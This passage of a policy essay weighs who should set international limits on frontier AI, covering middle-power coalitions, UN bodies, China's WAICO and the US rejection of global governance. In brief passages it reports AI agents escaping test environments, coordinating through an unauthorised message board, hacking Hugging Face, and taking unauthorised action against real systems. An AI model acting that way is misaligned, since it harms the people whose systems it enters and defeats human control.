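Several states without frontier developers have been moving closer to Washington instead. In November, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain joined the United States in a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. The US State Department said that no country could secure the foundations of this supply chain alone. That admission is useful to anyone bargaining with the United States,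 but the declaration is about securing supplies and does not address limits on how the chips are used.

Forethought's *how can the middle powers avoid getting* recommends going further in this direction. Its author expects American companies to develop superintelligence and thinks the United States might then produce, say, 99 per cent of the world's output. The paper therefore argues that Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan should take advantage of the United States' need for their help in beating China. This plan uses the same leverage for nearly the opposite purpose. A Dutch government that had promised to help one side win could not very credibly threaten to stop supplying that side unless it slowed down.

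### What they have put into law

The signatories want companies to accept mandatory tests, but how many signatories already require them? *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, including France, Japan, Kenya and Peru. It counts a place as a middle power if no company headquartered there had trained a model with at least 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are well-known developers, but both fall below that threshold.

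Between June and July, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance. They recorded every relevant provision in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search of one area found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

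The team found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. Only the European Union had binding rules in all four areas. Japan and Kenya had provisions in every area, but none were binding. South Africa had no provisions after withdrawing its draft AI policy in April.

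Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated. That includes Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, whose leaders or ministers all called for mandatory testing two months later. They may have changed their minds over a frightening summer, or they may find it easier to ask for such rules internationally than to pass them at home. Developers can fairly ask why these governments have not first required testing in their own markets.

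Even where public bodies evaluate models, almost none can act on what they find. Bans on particular uses outnumber bans on abilities by nearly four to one, so the authorities mostly have to wait until somebody misuses a system.

The study covers the content of the rules, not whether anyone follows them, and a company may well treat official guidance as binding. Schwab and colleagues chose their sample for variety, so the percentages do not describe middle powers in general. They also based their four areas partly on the EU's AI Act, which they acknowledge inflates the EU's score.

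Some critics think middle powers shouldn't attempt this kind of regulation. Schwab and colleagues discuss Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, who argues that such regulation never did much to restrain frontier development and is now counterproductive. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and enforcing it against American developers is politically risky. No international agreement can bind a US government that regards domestic AI as a matter of sovereignty. Regulation with effects abroad used to work partly because few politicians paid attention to it, which is no longer true. Leicht would rather have middle powers govern how people use AI within their borders.

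A related argument is that the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to adopt European rules worldwide because running two systems costs more, may be weaker for AI than it was for data protection. Data protection rules made firms rebuild their databases, but an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the extra documentation. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would be expensive.

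The reply is more convincing for testing than for paperwork. If a European evaluator finds that a model can help design a biological weapon, the developer and every other government can learn of it, and the developer will struggle to justify releasing the model unchanged elsewhere. Leicht's own alternative also depends partly on tests, because a government cannot sensibly decide where hospitals or banks may use a model without knowing what it can do.

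But he is right that one country's rules will seldom change what a laboratory in San Francisco does. Schwab and colleagues partly agree. They think middle powers acting individually cannot write a treaty that binds frontier developers, but can build much of the machinery such a treaty would need.

### An agreement to deter superintelligence

Researchers at the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI think middle powers could do much more if they were willing to threaten the developer states. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, their proposal from late 2025, warns of human extinction, as the MIRI draft treaty does. It also warns that even if the technology stayed under control, the first superpower to have it might permanently dominate everyone else. The researchers say a middle power that sides with a superpower is making a "Vassal's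 Wager", trusting that its protector will win safely and then respect its independence.

Under one proposal, middle powers would sign a binding agreement without waiting for either superpower. Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and refuse to import their AI services. A country that carried on with dangerous research outside an agreed verification system would face targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would impose each penalty at the same time, so the target could not easily single one out for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence on the grounds that such research amounts to an imminent attack.

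The agreement would come into force once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, no member would have to face the consequences of confronting a superpower. As the group grew, trade with it would become more valuable and countries would lose more by staying out, until one superpower joined and left the other isolated.

The population requirement is the harder of the two to meet. By rough current figures, the 20 countries behind the launch of the Finnish–Norwegian call produce about 15 per cent of the world's output but have only about 6 per cent of its people. India alone would take them past the population threshold. Without India, they would need several countries as populous as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. Unlike the MIRI draft or a coalition of democracies, the rule would therefore give large developing countries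 a strong bargaining position from the start.

It is much less certain that the members would stay united. The United States could offer one of them an exemption from tariffs, or threaten to withdraw military protection from another. In June it showed that it could cut off foreign access to leading models overnight. The members could punish any that left the treaty, but only if the rest feared superintelligence more than losing their main ally, and few governments are close to that point. The threat of force is even weaker, because both superpowers have nuclear weapons and none of the launch signatories has its own.

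The plan's proponents concede that it depends on timing. Economic pressure might work while superintelligence still looks distant, but a superpower that believed it was a year from total victory might put up with any embargo.

### Whether a state gains standing by becoming a developer

Middle powers could try to develop frontier models themselves instead of putting pressure on the existing developers. The Paris Peace Forum's blueprint calls suitable countries "bridge powers" and proposes that they build these models together, pooling resources that none of them has enough of alone.

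If influence over limits depends on being able to exceed them, states without frontier developers should gain influence by developing frontier systems together. An agreement between the United States and China would be worth much less if a third group could train equally capable systems, so they would need that group's consent. The group would also have something to give up in return for concessions. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Finland and Estonia made a similar case in a letter to their EU partners this autumn. They called European frontier models a foundation for Europe's influence over the future of AI.

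The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the EU is raising about €30 billion for seven large AI computing centres, while it estimates that technological independence would cost at least €500 billion. Canada has just put $1.6 billion into Cohere. By the blueprint's own figures, all countries other than the United States and China have only about a tenth of the world's AI compute between them, and American companies own some of that.

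A joint project can also give its members a stronger voice in negotiations while making them lose interest in the limits they originally wanted. The project would take years, and during that time its members would have a reason to oppose any cap that stopped them short of the frontier. The MIRI draft's ceiling would make the project illegal. If the project succeeded, three groups would be racing instead of two, and the new one might be as reluctant to stop as the others.

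Learning to test models is cheaper and has no such drawback. Finland and Estonia also want Europe to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently. In July, for example, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, over ten test runs, of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people, according to Schwab and colleagues. A government with findings like these can contribute to a negotiation over thresholds, but it would still have no veto and would depend on developers to give its testers access.

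### Whether the call is empty without Washington and Beijing

Norwegian experts soon called the Finnish–Norwegian text toothless. Eriksen (2026), in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, quotes Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, as saying that a prime minister's signature does not control what an American company develops. Goodwin thinks Europe regulates too readily and innovates too little, though he accepts that such appeals may help in the long run. Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, pointed out that there is no treaty, obligation or sanction, only a promise to want rules. Støre himself concedes that international control cannot succeed without the United States and China.

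This is a fair description of the text, but some of what the signatories want does not depend on the two governments joining. Thirty countries can share incident reports and testing methods among themselves. Norway and Britain have already agreed to exchange knowledge about the risks of advanced systems, although Britain was not among the original signatories.

Middle powers can also deal with the companies directly. In November, France launched the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed alongside ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US government did not sign, but its treasury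 secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the meeting by video, as cash.ch's *KI-Risiken* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, have therefore made promises to foreign governments that their own government has not endorsed.

These promises are voluntary, and Google and Meta have not made them. In *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up. The critics are right about a cap or a halt, since the developer states would have to enforce it. Middle powers can prepare the tests and the reporting system for such an agreement, and perhaps make refusing it more embarrassing, but their action cannot replace the agreement.

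### Whether existing law would be quicker

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, objects to the call for almost the opposite reason. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, says politicians are losing control of companies, not of a technology. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on undisturbed. He says the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and the laws against hacking, and by making developers liable. He expects the reckless behaviour would soon end if executives faced prison and their companies faced fines in the billions.

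Spielkamp is right about the timetable, and nothing in the call prevents a government from prosecuting a company now. But most of the signatories are not part of either government he names. Kenya has no binding AI rules to enforce, and it could hardly bring an American executive to trial in Nairobi. If the remedy is enforcement by Washington and Brussels, everyone else depends on their willingness to enforce.

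The existing laws also have gaps. Hacking offences usually require intent, which is difficult to prove when an AI agent broke into a system that nobody had told it to enter. The EU's AI Act puts binding duties on the developers of the most powerful models, but the code of practice that details those duties binds only the companies that have signed it, as Schwab and colleagues explain. Fines and prison sentences may deter carelessness, but they mostly come after the harm, so they are little use against a danger that could be irreversible.

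The EU members among the signatories have the least excuse for waiting, because they can enforce the AI Act while diplomats discuss an institution. The evidence from enforcement would help those diplomats decide what the institution should check. The other signatories could pass their own testing laws without anyone's permission. If thirty of them chose the same test, a developer would have to meet one set of requirements instead of thirty.

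## The view that every state must help to write the rules

Many governments think that rules for a technology that reaches every country should come from a process open to every country. On this view, a state may take part because its people will live with the results, even if it has no frontier developer and nothing that the developers want. If thirty governments agreed on a common test for frontier models, more than 160 members of the United Nations would have had no part in choosing it.

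### What governments asked for in 2026

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, put the position most plainly at the UN General Assembly on 24 September. She argued that AI would affect every state, so the world needed "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Jahangir and Hendrix collected her statement and those of ten other governments. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. Ronald Lamola, South Africa's foreign minister, wanted Africa to have a stake in the rules. Türkiye and South Africa had also backed the Finnish–Norwegian call that week, so a government can support both a coalition and a universal process.

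The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, told the Assembly that the digital divide must not become an "intelligence divide". The country's foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had too little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

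Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, spoke at the same Council meeting as Amodei and Altman. He said that everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so decisions about them "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he wanted states to deal with AI development and deployment in UN forums with universal participation. On 24 November, Ambassador Syed Haider Shah told the Council that all member states should take part in developing technologies that matter to humanity, Anews reported. That debate was about conflict resolution, and Shah mainly wanted to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control.

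AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But these governments wanted different things. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender his country's technological future to "paranoia". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI in advance. A forum open to every state would include both governments. The governments that asked for a universal process also said much more about who should write the rules than about how strict the rules should be.

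### The reasons behind the demand

Several arguments support the demand, but they do not all justify the same kind of standing. One is fairness to people at risk. The prime minister of Belize, John Briceño, warned that badly governed AI could expose critical systems, displace workers and leave developing countries dependent on rules made elsewhere. This argument is close to what philosophers call the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. But if people should have a say because they could be harmed, it is hard to see why Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, should count for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion.

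Equal votes for states need a different justification, usually sovereign equality, the principle on which the UN Charter is based. Mottley's phrase "every State" fits this principle. Sovereign equality also protects governments that want no common rules, because nobody can bind the United States by treaty without its consent. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, instead defended each nation's right to develop its own models according to its own goals.

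A wider process could also produce better information about harm. Inter Press Service reports that Tonga is introducing AI tools that let citizens deal with the government in their own language, and that AI monitoring helped Kiribati recover about $2 million in illegal fishing fines. Kanni Wignaraja, who directs the UN Development Programme's work in Asia and the Pacific, called these real wins, but within a system the Pacific did not design. Officials in Tonga might well notice safeguards failing in Tongan that a developer testing mostly in English would miss. That is a good reason to give Tonga a way to report problems and a right to an answer, but it doesn't show that Tonga needs a vote.

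South Africa and the Democratic Republic of the Congo also mentioned their minerals. This is an argument from leverage, like the one middle powers make, and Barbados cannot use it. It is also unclear how much leverage the minerals give. The Congo produces most of the world's cobalt, but manufacturers use cobalt mainly in batteries, so withholding it would probably do little to slow the training of a frontier model.

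### Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping

Some governments fear that limits on AI will keep the field's current leaders ahead. Pakistan has expressed this fear most sharply. When Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", Dar replied that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

He told the Council that humans must stay in control of how fast AI's capabilities grow and what they become. He also welcomed the recognition that competition was driving a race no one could win safely, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026). He did not reject limits, but he worried that a few countries would set the pace while restrictions held back the others, and that a safety agenda would become a strategy of "technological exclusion".

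The worry is older than Amodei's proposal. In September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister warned the Council that AI must not become a tool of "technological monopoly", as Dawn reported in *Pakistan calls for AI to be regulated under UN charter*. Shah raised the worry again this November, according to a Turkish report, *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. He said that measures taken in the name of security must not block other countries' access to technology, and that every state keeps the right to use it for peaceful purposes.

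Pakistan has used similar reasoning about nuclear weapons. For well over a decade it has held up talks at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on banning the production of material for bombs. It argues that a ban on future production would leave India with the larger stock. The argument is reasonable, since a freeze favours whoever is ahead when it starts. But no negotiation has taken place, and both countries have remained free to produce more.

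A compute ceiling could have the same effect as a ban on new production. Under MIRI's draft treaty, people would keep using existing AI, including models trained with far more computation than the new ceiling allows, but a Pakistani company could never legally train a model to match them. Companies already past the ceiling when the treaty began would keep their lead. How unfair this is depends largely on who can use the existing models. If hospitals in Lahore could use them on the same terms as hospitals in Boston, Pakistan would lose the profits and prestige of building its own but still get many of the benefits.

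In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department to Anthropic left foreign users, including those in allied countries, without Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nineteen days. No foreign government had a vote on the order or on its reversal. This supports an important part of Dar's argument, because it shows that one government can cut off other countries' access overnight.

The order is weaker evidence against pacing, because it restricted who could use finished models and did not slow the training of new ones. The United States acted under powers it already had, not under an international agreement, and it will keep those powers whether or not anyone negotiates limits. Pakistan is therefore already exposed to gatekeeping, and a treaty might give it some protection. For example, a treaty could require members to give notice and reasons before cutting off other members' access.

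A treaty could also separate restrictions based on danger from those based on nationality. If a model can help someone design a pathogen, there is a case for keeping it from careless users in Texas as well as in Karachi. The June order drew the line between Americans and foreigners, which makes the charge of gatekeeping hard to dismiss. The leading states have little reason to volunteer guarantees against such orders, so countries that want those guarantees would need to take part in negotiating the terms.

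### What the UN's new bodies can do

In 2025, the General Assembly set up a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI. The panel has 40 members, with one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority* mentions comparisons with the UN's climate panel, which assesses research for governments without telling them what to do.

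The AI panel's brief on autonomous agents, published as the Assembly opened in September, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents left their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and in July hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The panel treated a possible loss of human control as a matter of collective security, according to Outlook India. A brief like this can give a government with no testing institute of its own a reasonably independent account of an incident. But the panel can't enter a laboratory or force a company to hand over its records, so it relies on what others disclose or discover.

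The Global Dialogue is the forum open to every state, but its mandate does not include negotiating limits on frontier AI. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and exchange experience, to support the UN's development goals and close digital divides, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers and 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

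The Dialogue ended with a summary by its two chairs of what they had heard. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the chairs saw emerging agreement. The first was that AI holds great promise if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second was that gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. The chairs also recorded calls for more investment in all of these. Governments can speak at the Dialogue, but there is no draft rule for them to vote on.

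A proposed Global Fund for AI would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Guterres told the Geneva meeting that he would urge the General Assembly to create it. According to Dawn, Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president at the time, said it was "crystal clear" that the fund would be created but gave no amounts. The fund would not itself limit AI, but it could make limits easier to agree on, because a country promised computing power has more reason to accept a ceiling on how much anyone may use. It could also help small states employ people who understand technical drafts, without whom a seat at the negotiations is much less useful.

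The rest of the UN has more authority, but that authority is hard to use for limiting AI. The General Assembly can vote to start treaty negotiations, but its resolutions cannot oblige a company or a state to stop training a model. The Security Council can impose binding duties, but the United States and China can each veto them. In September, France convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI. Kratsios rejected international governance on behalf of the United States, and China took the opposite position.

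### China's organisation: universal forum or bloc?

Nine days after the Geneva meeting ended, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says the agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops beneficially, safely and fairly.

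WAICO's Council takes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council may create working groups and admit any non-member state as an observer, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. None of these functions is a limit on frontier development, although safe AI is among the organisation's objectives.

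PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes WAICO as open to all sovereign states and relays a Chinese analysis that contrasts this openness with American export controls and exclusive small groups. At the launch, Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table," according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The membership is much narrower than that. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) counts as founders, besides China, Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones. Neither the United States nor any member of the European Union signed. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan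 and Vietnam followed on 31 July. That made at least 34 signatories, which are less than a fifth of the UN's members but have about a third of the world's people, roughly half of them in China.

WAICO is probably better described as a club open to new members than as a bloc. China hosts it and is by far its strongest member in AI, but Kazakhstan belongs to WAICO and also signed the Finnish–Norwegian call, and countries such as Brazil and Indonesia are not Chinese allies in any strict sense. A country that joins now accepts a founding text that China and its first partners have already settled, just as it would have to accept terms set by others under the American-led schemes. WAICO is also outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), so a UN member has no seat in it until it signs.

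Pakistan's position is slightly odd, because Dar asked the Security Council to avoid fragmentation and keep AI in universal forums under the UN, but in the same speech he praised WAICO, which Pakistan had helped to found. One likely reason is that China currently has more to offer. The conference where WAICO was launched also brought an offer of 5,000 specialised training places for developing countries, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), while the UN's fund still had no money.

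Support for open-source AI is China's most direct answer to gatekeeping. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough hardware can run it, and no government can recall every copy. The Commerce Department could not have withdrawn Fable 5 from users who already had it on their own machines. For the same reason, nobody could withdraw an open model that turned out to be dangerous. An organisation that promotes open models but also wants safe ones will have to decide which are too capable to publish, which would also be a kind of gatekeeping.

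### Why the leading states might want everyone in early

The speeches in New York were mostly about what powerful countries owe to others. In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, Adan asks what powerful countries would gain from including them. She wrote it for the research organisation GovAI shortly before Britain's 2023 AI summit, when most of the important discussions were happening in bodies such as the G7 and the OECD.

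Adan takes the case for small groups seriously. Besides the familiar points about speed and the source of the risk, she notes that rules made by small groups can spread. A plan for a global minimum tax, for instance, began in the OECD and the G20 and came to include more than 130 countries.

Her main reply is that AI spreads too. As development gets cheaper and more people learn how to do it, many countries will eventually have abilities that only a few have today. An agreement among the present leaders will then fail unless more countries have joined it. For some dangers, a single country can expose the whole world, for example by failing to stop the publication of a tool that helps people design biological weapons.

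How urgent this is depends on the limit. A compute cap might work for some years with few parties, but a rule on biological design tools would need nearly every state to join from the start. These tools need comparatively little computing power, and Adan points out that many countries may already be able to build harmful ones.

She also expects countries that join early to be more committed later, and warns that a first draft can lock in terms that deter other countries. She thinks the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement faltered because they excluded countries and made them suspicious. Neither example seems to fit cleanly. France, which was part of the investment talks, pulled out in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012.

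Members of the drafting group ended both agreements, so the two cases are better evidence about losing support at home than about how excluded states behave.

Her warning about rival coalitions has held up better. In 2023 she wrote that excluded countries might turn to China, which had recently announced an AI study group within BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. China now has WAICO, with Brazil and Ethiopia among its founders. Exclusion surely made joining more attractive, though it may not be why WAICO exists, since China had its own reasons to want such an organisation.

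Small groups can also invite outsiders as guests. France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in this year's G7 discussions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Inviting guests is quick and provides some of the expertise Adan wants. But the host chooses the guests and may not reinvite one who raises an unwelcome subject.

### Whether the UN has produced anything but talk

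When the UN launched its two AI bodies in September 2025, Isabella Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House called them a symbolic triumph but expected them to be "mostly powerless". On limits, she has been right. The Geneva meeting was never expected to take concrete decisions, and one of its chairs, Egriselda López, promised only good "foundations". The next Dialogue is in May 2027, ten months after the first, which is a long time in AI development.

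But governments gave the Dialogue a mandate to talk, so its failure to produce limits is weak evidence about what a universal negotiation could do. Smaller groups have not produced limits either. The United States and China have a channel for incidents, and the Finnish–Norwegian group has issued an appeal. American opposition is an obstacle in all these settings, and a government that rejects global governance in front of 193 states is unlikely to accept it in a smaller group.

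One problem with the universal view is that a few objectors can hold up any process that needs everyone's agreement. The convention that Erdoğan wants could avoid this if the General Assembly adopted the text by majority vote. But the objectors could then stay out, and if they included the United States, the treaty would not cover most of the companies it was meant for.

Discussion at the UN still has some value in the meantime. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, see the Dialogue as a rare opportunity while other opportunities for cooperation are shrinking. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the coalitions and the arrangement between the United States and China might eventually come together in the UN's processes. That would require a text for the UN to discuss, and nobody has submitted one so far.

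Mottley's demand, as worded, also falls short of a veto. If ten governments drafted a text, published it, took proposals from all 193 UN members and answered them within a few months, Barbados would have had its opportunity to shape the rules. Pakistan would probably want more, because a right to comment would not have kept Anthropic's two models available in June.

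## The view that no international body should limit development

Barbados, Pakistan and the signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian call all want common rules for frontier AI, though they disagree about who should write them. The Trump administration doesn't want common rules and thinks each government should regulate its own AI industry as it sees fit. If that view is right, no outside state can claim a part in negotiating limits, because there should be no such negotiation.

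Several other governments defended national freedom over AI at the UN in September 2026. Argentina came close to the American position. Nigeria and India, which are often grouped with it, did not reject international rules outright in their remarks on AI, and their reasons were quite different.

### The American refusal

On 22 September, António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage the risks of AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Later that day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control the technology. RedState's *Trump* (2026) transcribes his remarks on AI at length, and much of what he said there was about competition. He said that whoever wins AI "wins", and that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead.

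Kratsios, his science adviser, gave the Security Council a fuller argument the next day. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share good practice and help countries build their own capacity.

Most diplomats know little about how frontier models work, and a bad rule in a treaty can be hard to remove, but this is a better argument for hiring experts than for having no rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs people who understand reactors, although many of its member states have never had one. Some limits, such as a cap on chips, also require little understanding of the models. Kratsios thinks national legislators should regulate frontier AI, although few of them understand it either.

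His second argument was about accountability. According to Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026), he said that Americans' elected representatives would make rules for Americans, and told other governments to "do the same for your people". This argument is more persuasive, because voters can remove a legislature that regulates badly but not an international regulator.

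The appeal to sovereignty doesn't rule out a treaty, because a sovereign country can choose to accept limits, as the United States has done with nuclear weapons. To justify refusing all limits, the administration must also argue that shared limits would be unnecessary or harmful.

Kratsios saw no reason to pause development. He said the US government had worked with frontier companies on testing, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses (MeriTalk, *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). The administration also thinks the worst dangers are exaggerated. Trump has called the existential threat a "hoax" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*), and in 2025 Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" (CSIS, *What the UN Global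 Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*).

The administration accepts some government control over AI but rejects a foreign say in how it uses that control. Trump told the Assembly that the Justice Department would watch the technology closely and that law enforcement could "rein things in" if necessary. Roytburg reports that in an earlier social media post, Trump claimed "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled out Amodei. In June, the Commerce Department went as far as cutting off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models.

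This position also allows for some cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that American officials were discussing with allies joint responses to certain security threats, and Washington has since agreed to the incident channel with Beijing. Neither measure would limit what a country could build.

### Sovereignty as an American export

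In New Delhi in February, Kratsios had already rejected global AI governance. According to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*, he said that no country could realistically be self-contained in AI. For him, "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best available technology for the benefit of one's own people.

In June, Jacob Helberg, an under secretary at the US State Department, took this further. In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026), he criticised the UN for encouraging every country to have its own computers, data and models. He thought countries that copied what already existed elsewhere would stay a generation behind. Two days later, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), he offered "innovation sovereignty" as an alternative, meaning the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs.

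This is reasonable economic advice for many countries. A small state that spends its budget on a mediocre model may do worse than one that rents a good model and builds something useful with it. But the advice favours the United States, since American companies would be renting out many of those models. Helberg published the essay on 23 June, while foreign users were still locked out of Anthropic's two models. A government that followed his advice would be free of any global regulator but would depend on decisions made in Washington.

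### Argentina's case against regulating in advance

Milei's objection applies to national regulators as well as international ones. Infobae's *Javier Milei prometió en la ONU no regular la IA* (2026) reports that he told the Assembly the state is a collection of officials and bureaucrats, not an abstract creature. He argued that giving them control over innovation lets some people limit what everyone else may create.

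Río Negro's *Carrera por la Inteligencia Artificial* reports that Milei also said the printing press, the steam engine, electricity and the internet had all raised fears about what they would destroy, especially jobs. The world had about 800 million people when the Industrial Revolution began and now has more than ten times as many. If the number of jobs had stayed the same, he said, more than 90 per cent of people would be unemployed. He accepted that AI calls for prudence, but said that fear should not automatically become obedience.

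This is a fair reply to people who assume that there is a fixed amount of work. It does not address the worries behind most proposals to limit frontier AI, which concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. Waiting for evidence of harm can work when the harm is local and people can repair it, as when governments learned to regulate steam boilers after many had exploded. Waiting for an engineered epidemic before regulating would allow far greater harm.

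Milei's position is also a bid for investment. He wants Argentina to be the world's most competitive place to develop AI, and has offered companies tax benefits, critical minerals, energy and talent. He said the West must lead the technology and that he fully shared Trump's view on this. Argentina has no lead in AI to protect, but it hopes to host some of the development done by American companies.

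### Nigeria, India and the chance to catch up

Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He was delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, which allAfrica published as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026). He attributed much of the anxiety about AI to distrust between people. He then described what the country is building, from broadband to research institutions, and invited the world to work with Nigeria's young people.

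The comparison to a knife suits the hospital and farming tools that Nigeria wants. It fits less well for an AI agent that breaks into a computer system without being told to, because a knife doesn't act by itself. Rejecting "paranoia" also doesn't mean rejecting international authority. In the same speech, Shettima demanded at least two permanent African seats on the Security Council, with a veto for as long as vetoes exist.

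On 26 September, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, claimed a right for each nation to shape its own AI ecosystem, including its own models. IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports his argument that countries should be able to choose which models to develop and how to use them, instead of all following one path. He also complained that "market denial" was undermining developing countries' right to industrialise, according to NDTV's *Every Nation Has Right To Shape Its AI Ecosystem*. He did not connect this complaint to AI, but India has reason to, because the previous US administration's rules on AI exports put it in a second tier of partners until Trump repealed them.

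India's claim conflicts with the American one. Jaishankar defends each country's right to develop its own models, while Helberg advises most countries not to duplicate what others have built. Trump wants to keep a lead that India would like to reduce. Both governments can object to a global regulator, but they would probably disagree about almost any specific limit.

If states agreed on a compute ceiling so high that only the largest American and Chinese training runs would reach it, Indian and Nigerian developers could carry on as before and might even catch up a little. Trump would have the most to object to. If states instead let existing developers continue but barred new ones, an American government might be tempted to agree, but India would surely refuse.

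The absence of limits has not helped poorer countries catch up so far. The American share of new AI compute has grown since 2024 with no international cap in force. Governments that want to catch up therefore have a reason to examine each proposed limit and some reason to want a part in writing it. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) reports that Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, told the same Assembly that developing countries could not just host data centres "while decisions about AI are made elsewhere".

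### China's support for governance without a slowdown

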